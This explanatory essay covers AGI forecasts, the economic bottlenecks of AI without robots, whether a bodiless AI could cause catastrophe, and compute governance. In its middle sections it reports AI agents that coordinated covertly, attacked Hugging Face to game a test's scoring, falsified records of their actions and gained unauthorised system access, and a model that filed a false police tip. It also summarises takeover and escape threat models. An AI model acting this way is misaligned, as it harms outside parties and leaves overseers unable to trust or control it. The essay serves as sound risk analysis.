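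On cognitive work, this standard is much higher than that of Metaculus's strong question, which requires exam answers, short programs and a convincing conversation. Yet the group's forecasts centre on about the end of 2027, more than two years before the strong question's median. The model-car task may explain some of that difference, but who makes the forecasts probably matters at least as much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) looked at the same evidence and put the chance of an AI that could take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, whereas Lifland and colleagues thought it likely.

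Older forecasts show the effect of the forecaster even more clearly, because 80,000 Hours compares groups that used roughly the same definition as Metaculus's strong question. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later, Samotsvety, another group of superforecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. The dates are 18 years apart even though the definition was almost the same, but part of the difference is due to timing, because ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts.

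Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Moving every AGI date earlier on this basis would be risky, because the four trends behind Todd's own forecast all concern software: initial training, reinforcement learning, more computation while answering, and better tools around the model. None of them directly measures robot dexterity, such as the ability to fit a small part into a model car.

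### How to read an AGI date

A forecast date for AGI means little unless the reader knows which tasks the AI has to do, how reliably it has to do them, and whether it has to be deployed or only demonstrated. The reader also needs to know whether the date is a median or some other figure.

| Forecast | Tasks | Standard | Demonstrated or deployed? | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, strong question: April 2030 | Conversation, exams, programming and one model car | One success is enough for the conversation and the car | Demonstrated, or credibly announced | Median |
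| Grace and colleagues: 2047 | Every task, including physical ones | Better and cheaper than workers | Feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it | 50% point of an averaged forecast |
| Lifland and colleagues: before 2028 | All white-collar work | Better than top experts | Able to automate the work, whether or not companies use it | 35–65% chance |

The reliability a definition requires can change the forecast date by years, even if the list of tasks stays the same. A robot that builds the model Ferrari once in 50 attempts could meet the Metaculus definition, but it would be too unreliable for commercial work. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the machine must do the work better and more cheaply than a person, which rules out most systems that succeed only occasionally.

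None of these three forecasts predicts when AI will be doing most of the work. Companies would still have to buy the system, reorganise jobs around it and, for physical work, obtain enough robots. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes the time until somebody develops an AI with particular abilities from the time until it affects the physical world. A newspaper report of "AGI by 2030" may refer to either.

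A median also doesn't show how unsure the forecasters are. In July 2026, the Metaculus median for the strong question was 8 November 2030, but the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. That left a 25% chance of an earlier date and a 25% chance of a later one. Someone who wants to be ready in time may care more about the 25% chance of AGI before March 2028 than about the median.

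Other sites report an average instead. Manifold's market on the strong question has shown an "expected" date in 2036. Its scale runs to 2100, so a small chance of a very late date can make the average much later than the median. For example, if there is a 60% chance of AGI in 2030, a 30% chance in 2035 and a 10% chance in 2090, the median is 2030 but the average is 2037.5.

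## What could AGI change before capable robots exist?

If AI could do all computer-based work while people still did the physical work, software, mathematics and office jobs could change within a few years. Houses, power stations and medicines would probably change more slowly, because people would still have to build or test them. They would change faster if better planning could make up for some of the shortage of manual workers, or if people and AI could build enough robots soon.

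The situation is still hypothetical, since the best AI agents match professionals on fewer than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### How much work needs only a computer?

Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home. These jobs pay more than average and account for 46% of US wages. They also applied their method to 85 other countries and found that poorer economies had a smaller share of such jobs. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper bound.

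The share of jobs that can be done from home is a poor measure of the share of tasks that can. Nursing doesn't count towards the 37% because nurses can't work entirely from home. But nurses also type up records, which AI could do without touching a patient. Suppose that 37 out of 100 workers spend all day at a computer and the other 63 spend a fifth of their time at one. Computer work would then take up 37% + 12.6%, or about half, of all working hours.

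The estimate can also be too high. Dingel and Neiman counted most teaching jobs as possible from home, and schools taught remotely during the pandemic, but primary school teachers normally also do physical tasks, such as tying shoelaces and breaking up fights.

### The bottleneck calculation

Imagine a project that takes 100 hours, with 37 hours of computer work and 63 hours of physical work, one step after another. If AI makes the computer work instant, the project still takes 63 hours, so it goes 100/63, or about 1.6, times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest stays the same:

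total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a fraction p of a project's work needs only a computer, speeding up that work can't make the whole project more than 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If half of the work needs only a computer, the limit is 2. Most of the gain comes early. If the fraction is a little over a third, doing the computer work ten times faster makes the whole project about 1.5 times as fast, and doing it infinitely faster adds only about another 0.1.

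Even a 1.6-fold increase in output would be hard to achieve across a whole economy. If every product needs a fixed mixture of computer work and physical work, making the computer work instant leaves 37 of every 100 workers with nothing to do, while the other 63 produce as much as before. Output rises only if the 37 take up physical work. If all of them did, and were as good at it as everyone else, output would be 100/63, or about 1.6, times as high. In practice, many of them would be worse at physical work, so output would rise by less.

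### How far can planning replace labour?

The calculation assumes that computer work can never replace physical work, which is too strict. A video call can replace a flight, a better delivery route saves hours of driving, and a lighter bridge design saves steel and construction labour.

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A σ of zero means that the inputs always go together in fixed proportions. Suppose computer work starts at 37% of total costs, AI makes it unlimited, and the amount of physical work stays the same. In a standard model where σ is constant and below 1, output can then rise at most this many times:

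(1/0.63)^(σ/(1 − σ))

| σ | Highest possible output, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 64 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A small difference in σ therefore determines whether AGI without robots would be a moderate boost or an upheaval. Nobody knows the right value of σ for such a large change, and it would probably fall as the easy savings ran out. The first ten designs for a bridge may save a lot of steel, but the millionth probably won't save any more. In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, Dingel and Neiman warned that remote and on-site jobs probably complement each other a good deal, so their 37% figure doesn't translate directly into a share of output.

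AI could also make physical workers more productive by telling them what to do. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough note for the research organisation Forethought, suggests that workers could wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them. AI could also redesign production lines and coordinate large building projects.

They estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. Moving office workers into manual jobs could double output again. Together, these changes would multiply output by 12, which they round down to about 10.

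That seems optimistic. Well-run firms are productive partly because they have good workers, so multiplying the first two factors may count some of the same gain twice. Productive firms also tend to have better machinery, which advice can't replace, though Davidson and Hadshar make some allowance for this. If only 37% of workers have jobs that AI can take over entirely, moving them all into physical work gives a factor of 1.6, not 2. But even doubling physical output within a few years would be extraordinary, since it takes 35 years at 2% growth a year.

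Davidson and Hadshar also concede that workers might lose some freedom in exchange for the extra output. A warehouse where AI comments on every movement would be unpleasant to work in.

### From software to chips to factories

"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development.

The first loop involves only software. AI systems working as researchers on servers find more efficient ways to train and run AI, so the same chips can support more or better AI researchers, which find further improvements. This loop speeds up only if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. Otherwise, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of researchers, and progress slows.

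In the second loop, AI designs better chips. This loop takes longer because a factory has to make the chips. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories and power stations, and eventually more robots. Davidson and Hadshar call the rapid growth of this physical economy an "industrial explosion".

They expect it to start later than the software loop and to run more slowly at first. By their figures, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. They guess that robot technology doubles every one to four years. A company can also run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it finishes training, but would need years to build millions of robots.

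Davidson and Hadshar think that once robots can do all physical work, the number of robots could double in about a year, though they write "a few years" in one line of their appendix. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and more factories, so no single robot would need to copy itself.

US manufacturers produce about $1 of added value a year for every $2 of buildings and equipment they own. At that rate, reproducing those buildings and equipment would take about two years, and cheap AI labour might cut that to one.

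The other estimate starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and Davidson and Hadshar assume the robot does six times as much work by running day and night and matching the best workers. The robot would then pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises the payback time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year.

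They also expect robots to become easier to make as production grows, so the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three doublings, the first eightfold increase takes three years, the next 18 months and the one after that nine months. The world would have 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years.

They think the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, partly because populations of fruit flies and rats can. This is weak evidence about factories, since rats don't have to build chipmaking machines to reproduce. The last stage they describe is nanotechnology, the tiny machines that worried Mark Gubrud when he wrote about AGI in 1997.

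In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that a fully automated economy with today's technology could double its physical output about once a year. The calculation uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Today's economy can't grow that fast because extra factories need extra workers to run them, but an automated economy could build machines to do that work.

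In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. The first doubling is slower because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making more are scarce. In the meantime, investors compete for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods become more expensive at first, and more people may work in factories than before.

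Binder also considers a case where one task in 20 still needs people. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, which is the result of the bottleneck formula with p = 0.95. This assumes that anyone could learn the remaining task. If that task were repairing chip-making machines, skilled workers would run out much sooner.

### Would there be much of a delay?

Binder doubts that AI could do every remote job and still be unable to control a robot. Remote work includes animation and mechanical engineering, which require a grasp of space and movement, and people have operated mechanical arms remotely since the late 1940s. If Binder is right, robots would become capable at about the time AGI arrived on servers, and most of the delay would come from manufacturing the robots.

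Today's models fail to load washing machines, but they also fail at plenty of remote work. They aren't the AI that Binder has in mind, so their failures don't settle the question.

Binder's figures leave out the cost of the AI that controls the robot. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, but only if that AI costs almost nothing. In Playground's tests on real robots, the model cost $230 an hour. Binder expects the cost of AI to fall quickly, as it has for other tasks.

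The first wave of robot factories would need few people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. Building the factories would take around 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. If AI could do office work, far more office workers than that would be looking for jobs.

Time is harder to save. During the Second World War, the United States urgently needed synthetic rubber and spent heavily on it, but still took four years to build the industry from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière assume that human managers run the factories. AI managers might be quicker, but physical processes such as the setting of concrete would still take time.

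### Could research on servers race ahead?

Research can move fastest where a computer can check the answer. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall contrasts a mathematical proof, which software can check against formal rules, with a prediction of what a protein does, which somebody has to test in a living system. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) mentions a program from the company Sakana AI that takes software research from an idea to a draft paper and a simulated review, entirely on a computer.

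Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) presents scenarios, not forecasts, for how much AI could speed up research, and the results depend on its assumptions. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), statistics and computer science would produce about twice as much research with AI's current abilities, and up to 15 or 16 times as much if AI automated every non-physical step. In a simple bottleneck calculation, a 15-fold gain would require AI to take over about 93% of the work.

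AI research has a physical constraint, because a company has a limited number of chips. It has to divide them between running AI systems that do research and testing their ideas. Some of the tests need large models, because an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. If the company ran a million AI researchers and had few chips left for experiments, it would have far more proposals than results. If a tenth of a research project's time goes on training runs that nobody can shorten, even instant thinking would make the project at most ten times as fast.

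People who expect rapid progress reply that better researchers would need fewer experiments, because they could test ideas on small models, stop bad runs early and learn more from each result. That would help, but it is hard to know how much without having such researchers.

Davidson and MacAskill argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Software is much easier to change, but AI software improves only when somebody finds a better method, and good methods may run out. Binder's robot economy, by contrast, can grow by building more of the same factories. So the industrial loop could start years after the software loop but keep going after the software loop has stalled.

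### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, provide some evidence of a bottleneck at today's level of AI. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

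A laboratory's backlog of untested ideas can grow even when it is testing more of them. Suppose a laboratory had ten ideas a month and tested eight. With AI, it has 30 ideas and tests 12. Its backlog now grows by 18 a month instead of two, although it does 50% more tests.

Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. The scientists also described their own work, and the survey didn't measure how good the untested ideas were. A longer list of untested ideas matters little if most of them are poor.

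AI might help by choosing which ideas to test. If better choices raise the share of experiments that succeed from one in 20 to one in ten, a laboratory makes twice as many discoveries with the same equipment. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that Mihai Codreanu, who co-led a survey of scientists, expects AI to be useful for this. But about half of the scientists surveyed said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which may produce more successes but fewer important ones.

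Checking AI's work also takes time. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Mathematicians can do this checking on a computer, but biologists may have to do an experiment to check a prediction.

Robots could eventually do more of those experiments, but James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are expensive and mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate. Even perfect robots could not speed up some tests, such as a trial that follows patients for two years.

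*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. On average, over half of a scientist's science-related messages concerned reading and writing. AI can make both much faster, but a chemist who reads papers in half the time still has to wait just as long for reactions to finish.

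### What this means for an AGI "timeline"

Some changes could come years after AGI arrives, although people in AI often assume that their "timeline", meaning when they expect AGI, is also when the world will change. Suppose AI can do every remote job in 2030 and can control robots equally well from the first day. By Binder's estimates, electricity generation would double by about 2034 and again by about 2036. If robots needed another three years to become skilled, those dates could move to 2037 and 2039. In 2031, a city might have very few human accountants left, but its roads and houses would look much the same.

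If AGI arrives earlier, it can start designing robots earlier. But getting AGI a year sooner wouldn't necessarily bring the factories forward by a year, because some of the work on robots, power stations and chip plants is already under way and some can't be hurried. The gap between AGI and capable robots could also be small if ordinary robotics research produces those robots before AI can do every remote job.

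A forecast of AGI that counts only computer work doesn't predict when there will be enough robots to build most houses.

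## Could an AI without a body cause a catastrophe?

An AI without a body can already cause harm, because it can act through computer networks and through people. In July 2026, AI agents running on servers broke into another company's systems, and another AI model sent the police a false tip about a murder. Killing everyone would be far harder, because today's AI needs people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. Researchers' estimates of when AI could do without people differ by decades.

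### Harm, loss of control and extinction

People use the word "catastrophe" for outcomes that need very different amounts of physical ability.

| Outcome | What it means | Physical ability the AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury, theft or loss of services, from which people can recover | None of its own, if it can reach a computer system or a person |
| Loss of control | People can no longer correct or replace the AI that makes the important decisions | None of its own, as long as people keep doing the physical work |
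| Extinction | Nobody survives | Probably enough to keep going after human workers have died |

Humans could lose control of an AI without anyone dying. A dictator depends on millions of people to mine coal and repair turbines, but he stays in power because they can't easily all stop work at once. An AI could rule in the same way while depending on people for its electricity, as the computer does in the novel *Colossus*.

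A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expects that people could lose all control either quickly, to a rogue AI, or gradually. In the gradual case, companies and governments might hand over one decision after another because AI can make them better or more cheaply, so the AI would not need weapons to seize control.

### The case for doubting it

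Software can't hold a weapon. It can act in the world only through things that people own or operate, such as banks, factories and delivery vans, and those people can refuse to cooperate once they notice something wrong.

The AI also depends on people to keep running. A data centre needs constant electricity, its cooling pumps wear out and its chips eventually fail. Replacing a chip takes mines, chemical plants, specialised factories and ships, all with human workers. An AI that killed those workers would eventually stop running, even if it was more intelligent than they were.

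This is a strong argument against extinction in the near future but a much weaker one against harm, because an attack can do a lot of damage before anyone responds, and the attacker doesn't have to survive it.

### Three replies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI far better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking, making money, inventing technology and improving itself. It prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. It relies on people for physical work. In one example, the AI orders custom-made molecules and gets someone to mix them, by paying or deceiving that person. The mixture forms tiny machines that build more advanced ones.

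That would overcome the lack of a body, but it depends on a technology that nobody has built. The AI would also have to get the design right with very few experiments.

Holden Karnofsky tried to make the case without assuming superhuman intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagined an AI that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. His figures assume that training it takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second:

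10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is equivalent to about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people, and the copies could earn money to rent more chips. The number depends heavily on the assumptions. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million.

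Karnofsky compared these copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison makes the danger vivid but leaves out the sceptic's main point, which is that the AI's servers would depend on our power stations, whereas people on another planet would have their own.

He answered that the copies could recruit human allies to buy property and servers for them, or secretly use a company's servers while appearing to work for it. From there, they could make money, build factories and eventually acquire enough weapons to deter an attack, as some small countries do. He called these details speculative and deliberately did not address why the copies would want to do this.

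Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can expect to lose to a superhuman AI without knowing how it would win, just as a chess player can be confident of losing to the best program without being able to predict its moves. In their illustrative story, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer's control and gets people to work for it. It later spreads a disease that leaves the world short of workers, so the survivors build more robots and rely more on AI.

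The chess comparison works only if the two sides start out roughly equal. A beginner with a queen and two rooks can beat a world champion who has only a king. AI's dependence on people is also a disadvantage, and the chess comparison doesn't show whether it is small enough to overcome. Even in the story, Sable needs human workers until machines can replace them.

### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI began a test of its agents' hacking skills in which it intended each agent to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

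Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They tried to get a passing score anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

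Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. The main findings are probably sound, but smaller details could be wrong.

The break-in supports Karnofsky's assumptions that large numbers of agents can organise themselves without instructions and that they may try to hide what they are doing. But these agents were trying to pass a test. METR's findings don't describe a plan to seize power or survive indefinitely, and the group became much less active after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

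In the second incident, which involved no hacking, Anthropic had set its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

The tip was marked as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact".

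That seems fair for a single tip, but the case shows that an AI could affect the physical world with only a web form. If detectives had believed the tip, they might have knocked on an innocent person's door. This was still far from a catastrophe. Thousands of false tips could waste a lot of police time, but the police could close the form and ask people to telephone.

### How software could act on the world

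The evidence is strongest for attacks on computer networks. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests in which Claude had been told it had no internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

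Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of the models stopped its attack when it determined that the system was unrelated to the test. According to Axios, the incidents at both companies suggest that the models were working on their assigned tests rather than pursuing goals of their own. It remains conjecture that an AI could copy itself to outside servers, stay hidden for months and disable many essential systems at once.

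Money would make most other plans easier. AI can already do work that people pay for, though the AI shopkeeper in San Francisco lost money. Some people will also give it money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, though its human creator looked after the funds. Karnofsky's idea that AI could make huge sums by trading is much less certain, because it would be competing against traders who also use AI.

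AI can persuade people to change their opinions. In an experiment published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. This doesn't show that an AI could persuade an engineer to sabotage a power station, since the engineer would risk prison and the participants risked nothing by changing a survey answer.

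An AI that can pay people may not need to persuade them. Mowshowitz warned in *AI 154 Claw Your Way to the Top* (2026) that AI might hire people for physical tasks without consulting anyone. People already deliver parcels and assemble furniture for customers they never meet, so an AI could probably get ordinary jobs done. It is more doubtful that it could divide a large, harmful project into tasks that seem so innocent that no worker, supplier or bank notices.

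An AI without a body might also cause a catastrophe by taking control of existing machines. In December 2015, hackers remotely cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. An AI with similar skills could presumably do the same. But Ukrainian engineers restored the power within hours by driving to substations and operating switches by hand. Nobody has shown that an AI could keep control of many kinds of machinery for long while people tried to regain it.

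RAND, an American research institute, explored such an attack in four role-playing exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants played senior US officials facing a huge cyberattack. They later learned that it came from uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread through the world's networks and taken over robots, drones and controls for water and power. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, and they had no plan for finding the affected systems and shutting them down. The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread, so it tested the government's readiness, not whether an AI could do this.

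Whether these routes add up to a serious risk depends partly on how they combine. A plan that needs five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of working, has about a 3% chance of success. But an AI with five independent routes to the same goal, each with a 10% chance of working, has about a 41% chance of succeeding by at least one of them. Sceptics tend to think of a long plan in which every step must succeed, while people who are worried tend to think of many alternatives.

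### What would it take to kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, led a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked only at outcomes with no survivors, which excluded the collapse of civilisation because some people would live through it.

Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team concluded the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not cause extinction, because people live in too many places. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought engineered diseases could plausibly cause extinction if something also killed the communities that had isolated themselves. Very strong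 greenhouse gases, made secretly in enormous quantities, could do the same.

The team concluded that an AI would need to do four things:

- adopt the goal of causing extinction
- gain control of the physical systems that create the threat
- persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough
- keep operating without people, because it would have to deal with the survivors

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps by accident, though he expects extinction to be immensely difficult to cause. Nuclear war shows the difference between catastrophe and extinction most clearly. An AI that caused a nuclear war might kill billions of people while meeting only the second condition.

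The last condition is the hardest for software without a body. A disease can spread by itself, but it can't search for people on a remote island. The AI would need power, working chips and some way to act, but only for as long as the survivors held out. Even a large store of spare chips would be useless if the power station stopped after a week.

### When could AI do without people?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, tried to define this ability more precisely in a January 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She called AI self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every person had died. The AI would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build new data centres. It would also have to solve new problems as materials ran out or the climate changed.

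Cotra argues that an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. That would deter an AI that wanted to survive, but not one that was indifferent to its own survival or misjudged what it needed. Vermeer's argument applies to some of those cases, since even an AI with no interest in surviving would have to last long enough to kill everyone.

She doesn't think AI has to be self-sufficient for people to lose control of it. AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did important physical work, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions.

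Cotra forecasts that self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, their debate in the magazine Asterisk, he puts the chance within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots' bodies. Cotra thinks humanoids are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor, so better AI could make existing bodies far more capable. Lee thinks the bodies are a problem too, because they lack the sensitivity of human hands and break down too often, whereas a person can work for decades and a cut finger heals by itself.

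Repairs matter because they affect how many robots are working at any time. Once production is steady, that number is the number made each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. If factories made three million humanoids a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 on current plans, and each lasted three years, about nine million would be working at any time. If each lasted only a week, as in Lee's example of an elbow motor that wears out, there would be about 58,000. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people. Other machines could do some of that work, but 58,000 humanoids would clearly be too few to do the rest.

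Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone who works in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on unwritten knowledge about how particular machines behave. Cotra replies that companies will have good commercial reasons to train AI in those skills, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

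In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages of automation. At the first, "adequacy", machines can produce something without people, however badly. Farming hasn't reached this stage, because tractors and combine harvesters would produce nothing if every farmer vanished. At "parity", losing the AI would slow production more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", production would improve if people stopped taking part.

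She thinks AI research is close to adequacy, but that producing chips, power and everything else AI needs will take longer. Research done by AI could then lead to systems that learn physical skills from far less data. In her view, the remaining work would mostly be installing AI in enough places and making enough machines for it to operate. Lee's examples suggest this last part could take decades. He points out that delivery robots have been driving around university campuses for years and still aren't everywhere.

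If an AI is partly self-sufficient, the number of people it still needs could matter a great deal. An AI that needs tens of millions has to control or satisfy a large part of society, while one that needs a thousand could threaten or bribe them. Cotra suggests that these people wouldn't have to be experts, because they could wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's directions. Lee agrees that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people put up with it. But he thinks it would take far more than a thousand people, partly because the work is so spread out that a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody there.

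An AI might be able to become self-sufficient without robots. Cotra thinks a much more intelligent AI could direct laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee agrees that very clever AI would probably find some alternative to robots eventually, but thinks it might take decades. Doing without robots would be the biggest shortcut, and it is also the one with the least evidence.

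### What robots would add

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, consider what could happen if a criminal, a hostile government or an uncontrolled AI took over large numbers of robots. They count cars and drones as robots, as well as humanoids, and warn that a single software update could make millions of them dangerous.

Robots can injure people by accident, and a hijacked robot could follow or attack someone in their home. The attacker would not have to be there, which lowers their risk of injury or arrest. The largest attack the RAND researchers imagine is a coordinated one on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where about a million people live or work nearby. They are most concerned about robots that move easily, have skilful hands and carry powerful onboard computers. Such a robot could keep going if it lost its connection to a data centre.

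Weapons don't need a humanlike body or AGI. A small drone can kill someone, and a person can kill from a safe distance by controlling a machine. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remotely controlled robot. AI would let one person direct many more such machines.

Police and military robots could also remove a limit on rulers, who have always needed people to enforce their orders. In August 1991, when Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, members of an elite security unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. Robots would obey whoever controlled their software. Gubrud had a similar worry in 1997. A dictator could use such robots even if the AI had no goals of its own.

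Robots that repair power lines and run mines could matter more, even though they sound far less frightening. While people do this work, they can respond to an attack by repairing the damage or withholding their labour. The RAND researchers warn that if robots take over maintenance, there may not be enough trained people to restore services after an attack. An AI that controlled the robots would also no longer need people for this work, so it would lose one of its strongest reasons to keep them alive.

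### Does the robot picture mislead people?

The picture of a killer robot could lead people to dismiss a server-bound AI as harmless. Karnofsky lists "How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?" among the most common objections he hears. That is some evidence that people reason this way, but he hears it from readers who choose to write or talk to him. Researchers have studied what people picture when they think of AI, but to test whether the picture has this effect, an experiment would have to vary it and measure how seriously people took an AI without a body.

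The image of AI as a humanoid robot could also make people fear the wrong thing. Someone watching for humanoid soldiers in July 2026 would have missed both the Hugging Face attack and the false murder tip. Even specialists use the image loosely. RAND called its exercise "Robot Insurgency", although the participating officials first had to deal with a cyberattack. Karnofsky introduced his argument about AI without bodies by comparing it to the *Terminator* films.

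Robots still matter, however. On the evidence so far, an AI that wanted to outlast humanity would need an enormous number of machines or a radically new technology. Most of those machines would probably be diggers, factory arms and repair vehicles, and they would have to be built long before any attack. A company could build them for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of electricians.

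## Does dependence on data centres make AI easier to stop or regulate?

Dependence on data centres makes it easier to regulate the training of the largest models, because training them takes thousands of chips that governments can find and count. It also lets a company stop its own models quickly. It helps much less once other people have copies of a model's weights, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

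### Why chips are easier to control than software

AI needs data and algorithms as well as compute, the processing power used to train and run it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is the easiest of these to regulate because it can be detected and measured, access to it can be denied, and few suppliers make it.

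It is detectable because large-scale training uses so much equipment and electricity. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations would then need:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips for 90 days

With cooling and other equipment, those chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. A company would struggle to hide that much demand from its electricity supplier.

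"Excludable" means that one party can keep another from using something. A government can ban chip sales to a company, and a cloud provider can refuse to rent chips out. Model weights are much harder to withhold once someone has access to them. A 500-gigabyte file takes less than seven minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and the original owner still has it.

Trying to keep people from getting chips doesn't always work either. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, enough for three training runs like the one above.

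An inspector can measure compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Data and algorithms have no equally useful measure. For example, a gigabyte of textbooks may teach a model more than a gigabyte of spam.

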